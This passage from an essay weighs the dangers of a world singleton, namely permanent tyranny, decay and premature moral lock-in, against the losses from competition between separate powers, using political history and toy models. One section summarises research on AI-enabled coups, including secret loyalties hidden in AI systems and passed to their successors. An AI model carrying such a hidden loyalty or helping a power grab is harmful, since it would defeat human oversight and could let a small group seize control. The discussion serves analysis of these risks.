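If that country gave in and joined, no government would remain outside the coalition. Arms races between states would end, but so would the outside pressure that has helped bring down many of history's worst governments. People who disliked how the coalition ruled would have to rely on whatever limits its founders had built into it.

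### One failure becomes everyone's

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Its rivals may overtake it, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people can leave. Foreign inventions eventually reach it, and seeing more successful societies can inspire its citizens to reform or revolt. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, because no societies would exist outside it.

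Several of these correctives worked together in East Germany. Roughly three million people left for the West before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961, and many of those who stayed could still watch West German television. When Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more left. Protests grew, and little more than a year later the state no longer existed. People under a world government would have no other country to leave for.

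In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects even to a democratic world government. He argues that people harmed by its policies could not escape by moving to another country, and he thinks it would make voter ignorance worse. One vote among billions almost never changes anything, so a voter has little reason to study the issues, whereas someone deciding where to live has good reason to compare places carefully because the decision takes effect.

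Bostrom thinks a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. China's government did something similar in 1980, when it set up four coastal zones with freer markets and later copied what worked there. But a central government can also take such freedom away. China promised Hong Kong fifty years of autonomy from 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a security law that the authorities have used to jail many of the city's opposition politicians.

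Variety within a singleton helps most while the central authority is still willing to learn from it, because a region that had found a better way to live could demonstrate it to the authority but couldn't make the authority change course. To do what neighbouring states do now, regions would need rights that the central authority could not withdraw, such as the right to take in anyone who wanted to move there.

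### Permanent tyranny

A bad singleton might also last much longer than a bad state. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives, could rule the world indefinitely. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. The danger is limited if totalitarianism is short-lived by nature, but if these regimes were just unlucky, later ones could learn from their mistakes.

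Caplan thinks that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. To outlive its founder, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. They may lose that belief if they learn from the outside world, but a regime that isolates them falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it could isolate everyone and accept stagnation with no rival to overtake it. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

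North Korea suggests that some regimes can survive despite the dilemma. One family has ruled it for three generations, since 1948, even though neighboring South Korea is much richer and freer. The regime accepted falling far behind, and Chinese support and nuclear weapons have helped protect it from the consequences. A world regime would have no rival states, so it could accept stagnation without such protection.

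Two commenters on the excerpts disagreed about whether a good constitution would help. Herb Kahler favoured a democratic world government whose constitution limited its powers. James objected that governments already ignore such limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. Kahler answered that a world federation would have no foreign enemy, a would-be despot's usual excuse for emergency powers, and no army for him to corrupt. But steering would need an authority that could stop a bloc from launching early, and that authority would need something like an army. Despots can also find enemies at home, as Stalin did.

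In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least that long. This estimate accounts for the possibility that no world government forms. If there were a 50% chance of a world government forming in that time, and totalitarians could rule the world only through one, the chance of lasting totalitarian rule given a world government would be 10%.

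80,000 Hours puts the risk below 1% for roughly the next century, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a percent per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. They don't measure quite the same thing, since 80,000 Hours also includes regimes that dominate only a large part of the world. More importantly, its estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist anyone who tried to rule forever, but under an existing singleton there would be no outside powers to resist.

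Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over this danger. He thinks moderation and inaction are underrated, because many problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be less bad than the cure. This is good advice if the dangers of competition are small, and he thinks most of them are. Nuclear war is the only catastrophe in the book containing his chapter that worries him. A commenter called steven thought deaths from AI and nanotechnology were far more likely than Caplan allowed. Someone who agrees with steven could accept everything Caplan says about tyranny and still prefer that risk to the dangers of competition.

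Caplan wrote before anyone had AI that could replace officials and soldiers. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power, but their troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such cooperation.

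AI could help one person or a small group seize power in at least three ways. A leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in AI systems that appear to serve the public, and those systems could pass it on to the successors they help to design. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Under a singleton, one well-hidden loyalty in the system that enforces its rules could be enough to let someone take over the world.

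A world of separate powers would not be safe from dictatorship either. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill argues that superintelligence inherently concentrates power, partly because those who can spend the most on computing have access to the greatest cognitive abilities. The same pressure would exist inside every country, so ten separate powers could become ten dictatorships. But the dictators would still have rivals, and if a coup failed in even one country, a free society would remain outside their control.

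The Effective Altruism Forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* expresses doubt that a tyranny could survive for more than a hundred generations, on the grounds that genetic chance and bad choices of mate almost always spoil plans for such lasting rule within a few generations. A reply suggests that a world government could use genetic engineering to make people docile long before biological evolution could threaten its rule. A regime that left an AI to pursue its founder's aims would not need heirs.

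### Decay without competition

A singleton might instead decay over time and fail. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that some systems improve with time while others decay. Life on Earth as a whole has kept accumulating innovations, but individual organisms age and die. Industries with many different firms keep growing and innovating, while innovation falls sharply when a few firms dominate. Older firms also tend to grow more slowly, although they are no more likely to die than young ones.

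Large computer programs show how decay can work. As programmers add features and adapt the program to new hardware, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each change then risks breaking something else, so changes take more work and people make fewer of them. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but eventually someone usually writes a new program from scratch. Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in a similar way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his officials simplify and restructure Roman law, and Napoleon later adapted the result for much of Europe.

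It is unclear whether global institutions are more like an industry or a program. Without outside rivals, their officials could spend more effort on internal quarrels and on winning privileges for themselves. Hanson later added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which studied how long premodern states survived and found that they became more vulnerable as they aged. This is indirect evidence about a singleton, because those states had neighbours ready to exploit any weakness.

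Decay also makes permanent tyranny less likely. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, since governments seem to become less competent and accountable as they grow. If it collapsed, competition would resume and could undo the course the singleton had chosen. A government that only had to protect a fifty-year delay would have much less time to decay than one meant to last forever.

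Hanson is more worried about a government that stays competent at defending itself while its society declines. His example is a world government run by futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If its goal were to survive as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, it might be very good at stopping rivals from forming. Its culture could meanwhile drift until a comfortable population shrank towards extinction. *Dangers of Competent Governance* explains that the drift might get worse because strong government could allow much less competition between cultures. Weak government has allowed this competition, which has eliminated habits that make a society fail.

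But competition between cultures could also wear away art and friendship, as in Bostrom's scenarios. A habit can be bad for a society's survival and still be worth having. People who want to steer should therefore worry about Hanson's argument mainly in cases where a culture drifts into extinction or into something its own members would reject on reflection.

Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would resemble a large human bureaucracy, with its rigidity and its tendency to expand its own powers. A superintelligent machine might use evolutionary methods to increase diversity within its domain. But Hanson lists software among the things that decay most consistently, so it isn't a reassuring model for such a machine. A machine that could rewrite itself from scratch might avoid this decay, but its goals could change with each rewrite.

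### Stopping the search too early

A singleton could be stable, competent and kind, and still end the search for a good future too soon. MacAskill points out that someone asked to picture utopia may describe a society like ours without its most glaring faults and with plenty of what people want now. A well-meaning ruler might build that society and stop there. MacAskill thinks the best feasible futures could be so much better that the ruler would achieve only a small part of what was possible. Few people would complain, because their lives would be better than any in history.

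A single mistake by a singleton could lose most of the future's potential value. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, such as how well people live, how many resources they use, and how they treat digital minds. A ruler who got four of them exactly right but scored 10% on the fifth would achieve 10% of what was possible, while one who scored 90% on all five would achieve 59%.

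How long the ruler keeps looking for mistakes could therefore matter a lot. Suppose a ruler starts with five serious moral mistakes and has a 50% chance of discovering each one in any decade. The chance of having found all five is only 3% after ten years, but 85% after fifty. The ruler can't tell which mistakes remain, so when they stop looking will depend on how confident they feel, and AI advisers that flattered them could make them confident sooner.

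With no rivals to fear, a singleton could reflect for as long as it liked, whereas the two blocs might cut their fifty years short because each feared the other. But nobody could make a singleton go on reflecting. Separate powers could stop at different times, and one that discovered a mistake later could tell the others, though they might not listen.

This danger affects steering more directly than decay or bureaucracy does. A ruler who fixes the destination after ten years does what utopians do and ends the chance to leave it open. Tyranny and moral error can also reinforce each other, because people who fear a ruler won't point out mistakes.

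### Who could restrain the enforcer?

Restraint on an authority can come from outside, when others are strong enough to resist it, or from inside, when its own structure stops it from abusing its power. Outside restraint seems incompatible with a singleton, because the authority couldn't hold a bloc to the delay if that bloc could defeat it.

A middle way may be to make the authority stronger than any one member but weaker than all the members together. Suppose it controls 30% of the world's military strength and each of ten members controls 7%. If strength simply adds up, the authority can defeat any four members together, but any five can defeat it. The authority and the members would then jointly form the singleton, like the stable alliance that Bostrom gives as an example.

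This balance would be hard to keep if AI improved quickly. If the authority's strength grew fourfold while the members' stayed the same, it would have 120 units against their combined 70 and would no longer need their consent. The members would have to limit the authority's AI as strictly as it limited theirs, and have inspectors inside it. Five members could also overthrow the authority for bad reasons, such as to divide up the territory of the other five.

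### A minimal authority

One proposal is for the authority to enforce only a few background rules, as Bostrom's almost undetectable machine would, and leave everything else to the societies beneath it. A commenter on Hanson's essay suspected that any successful world government would mostly deal with threats to the whole planet and guarantee human rights, leaving most other matters to its parts. Simple rules also make abuse easier to spot. If the authority may only stop launches beyond the solar system, arresting a journalist would clearly exceed its powers. Hanson wonders whether keeping such institutions simple and separate from each other would be enough to prevent decay.

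A singleton given a narrow task may still need broad power. The US constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered a farmer, Roscoe Filburn, who had grown more wheat than federal rules allowed and used much of it on his own farm. The court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would affect the national price. In the same way, almost any activity within a bloc could affect its competitive strength, including how many children people have and how they train AI systems. An authority charged with restraining competition would therefore keep finding good reasons to extend its power.

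A minimal authority's equipment may be easier to limit than its legal powers. Machines that guard launch sites and can disable rockets would be poor at running a city or reading people's letters. The two blocs could limit the authority to such machines, although an AI clever enough to run them might be able to design other kinds. So a minimal authority can restrain a few visible forms of competition and remain fairly safe, but it would no longer be minimal if it had to restrain every form that could undo a chosen course.

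### Divided powers

Several separate bodies could share control of the authority, so that no single person could turn it against everyone else. Suppose seven people hold keys to it, and each has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a justified use of force.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified action fails |
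|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

If four or five of the seven keyholders must agree, an authority can in principle be both strong and hard to abuse. But the figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If all seven took advice from the same AI model, a secret loyalty in that model could sway them all, and the chance of abuse would be close to the chance that the model was corrupt. Dividing power among people therefore achieves little unless the AI systems they rely on have different designers and inspectors.

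The keys also have to control the machinery, because a general who could start the enforcement robots without them would not need to persuade anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that military AI systems refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, and that outsiders test them for secret loyalties. If that worked, these systems would be a check on their commanders, as soldiers have sometimes been. But testing for secret loyalties would require reliable methods for detecting hidden goals, which nobody has yet.

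### Commitments that expire

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests making all new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An institution could end on a set date unless its members voted to renew it. The treaty for Forethought's coalition would also be temporary. A time limit can also make reluctant countries more willing to join, as the interim terms of Intelsat did.

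A time limit restrains an authority only if someone can force it to give up power. In the Roman Republic, a dictator could take command in an emergency for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up their power on time. Then Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a time limit, though he later resigned, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The limit held as long as ambitious Romans had to fear rivals of similar strength, and it failed once a general had an army that nobody could match.

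Engineers could make expiry more automatic. The enforcement system might need a new code each year and shut down unless most of the members supplied their pieces of it. The authority would then lose power if its members did nothing, so they wouldn't have to fight it. But this would fail if anyone made a copy of the system that ran without the code.

Even if the expiry date worked, if both blocs knew that enforcement would end in year fifty, each would spend the later years preparing to move first. They could reduce this danger by making renewal the default and settling the division of territory well before the end, but this would also weaken the protection against an authority that had outlived its purpose.

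### Broad participation

A singleton that answered to many people would be less likely to serve only a few, and it would hear about more of its mistakes. 80,000 Hours cites figures from V-Dem, an institute that studies democracy, showing that about half of the world's countries are autocracies, and that in a fifth of them citizens can't vote for their leaders or legislators. A body with one vote for each government would therefore give autocracies about half the votes. Global elections could avoid that, but only if people in those countries could vote freely.

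Participation is also much easier to arrange at the start than later. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, a billion people could approve a constitution and have no way to enforce it once the machines stopped obeying it.

Freedom to move could make up for some of this. The authority could guarantee everyone the right to leave their region for any other that would take them. People still couldn't escape the authority, but they could escape a bad local government, and the flow of migrants would show which regions were failing. The authority's members would have to make sure it couldn't close the internal borders. Broad participation can help an authority find a better direction, but it restrains the authority only when participants control something the authority needs.

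### Rules for space

Rules for space could limit both the members and the authority. Whoever acquired the solar system's resources could have more power than everyone else combined. A fair ban on settlement would therefore have to apply to the authority too. Otherwise, the authority could take those resources while enforcing the ban, and end up in the position that the ban was meant to deny to the two blocs.

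Existing law offers little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but any member can withdraw with a year's notice. The delay that MacAskill proposes would leave time for superintelligent advisers to help draft a better treaty. But delaying is itself a decision about space that somebody would have to enforce.

Space settlement might eventually provide the outside restraint that a singleton on Earth would lack. If settled star systems are easy to defend, an authority could keep the peace for fifty years, supervise a fair division of the stars, and then lose its hold as settlers moved out of reach, largely regardless of whether it wanted to give up power. It could still refuse to let anyone leave, so the most dangerous period would be before the first settlers were safely away. After that, nobody could enforce a ban on cruelty among the settlers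 unless they had taken treaty bots with them.

### Weighing one authority against many powers

A simple illustration shows how a singleton's dangers compare with the losses from competition. Suppose a society is worth 1 if it goes well, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it goes badly. Separate powers each have the same chance of going well. They lose a share e of their value to competition, but a society that fails has a chance r of recovering because others set it a better example. Then:

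expected value of a singleton = p

expected value of separate powers = (1 − e) × (p + (1 − p) × r)

If p is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the singleton is worth 0.6. Separate powers would be worth 0.8 without any losses from competition, because half of the 40% that fail would recover. Separate powers do better than the singleton only if e is below 0.25. The table gives this limit for other values of p and r.

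| Chance that a society goes well (p) | Limit on e if r = 0.1 | Limit on e if r = 0.5 | Limit on e if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 54% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 5% | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the disagreement depends on. People who expect most societies to go well have little to gain from correction, so even modest losses from competition favour a singleton. Those who expect most to go badly should accept much larger losses to keep several powers in existence, provided the powers learn from each other. Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios imply that e could eventually approach 100%, and then no value of r would make separate powers the better choice.

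Spreading the risk doesn't raise the average by itself. Suppose ten powers each control a tenth of the world's resources, competition causes no losses, and no failed society ever recovers. Each power still has a 60% chance of going well, so the expected total is 0.6, the same as for a singleton. If the powers' fates are independent, however, the total varies much less. The chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 10,000, compared with a 40% chance of complete failure for a singleton, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid total failure should therefore prefer the ten powers, while someone who cares only about the average should be indifferent.

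Bostrom's reply about internal diversity changes the comparison in the singleton's favour. If a singleton's own regions gave it a one-in-four chance of recovering from failure, it would be worth 0.7, and separate powers would do better only if e were below 12.5%. If it could correct itself as well as separate powers correct each other, any loss from competition would make the singleton the better option. However, a group that seized the world by force might be less likely to rule well than an ordinary government. If that lowered the singleton's p to 0.5 and it had no way to correct itself, separate powers would do better with any e below 37.5%.

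Bad examples can spread too, as fascism did between the world wars. If a tenth of the societies that would have gone well copied a bad neighbour instead, separate powers would be worth 0.74 before any losses, and the limit on e would fall from 25% to about 19%.

Correction becomes much more valuable if a bad outcome is worse than nothing. Suppose a failed society is worth −1, and competition reduces the value of good societies but not the harm done by bad ones. With p at 0.6 and r at 0.5, the singleton is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Separate powers are worth 0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2, so they do better if e is below 50%. If a failed society is worth −4, the singleton is worth −1, and separate powers do better whatever e is. But their value is also negative if e is above zero, so on those assumptions the priority would be to make failure less likely.

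Separate powers can also cause harms that a singleton would prevent, such as wars and threats that somebody carries out. With failed societies worth −1 and e at 25%, separate powers are worth 0.4 and the singleton is worth 0.2. If conflicts between separate powers caused harm worth more than 0.2, they would be worse than the singleton.
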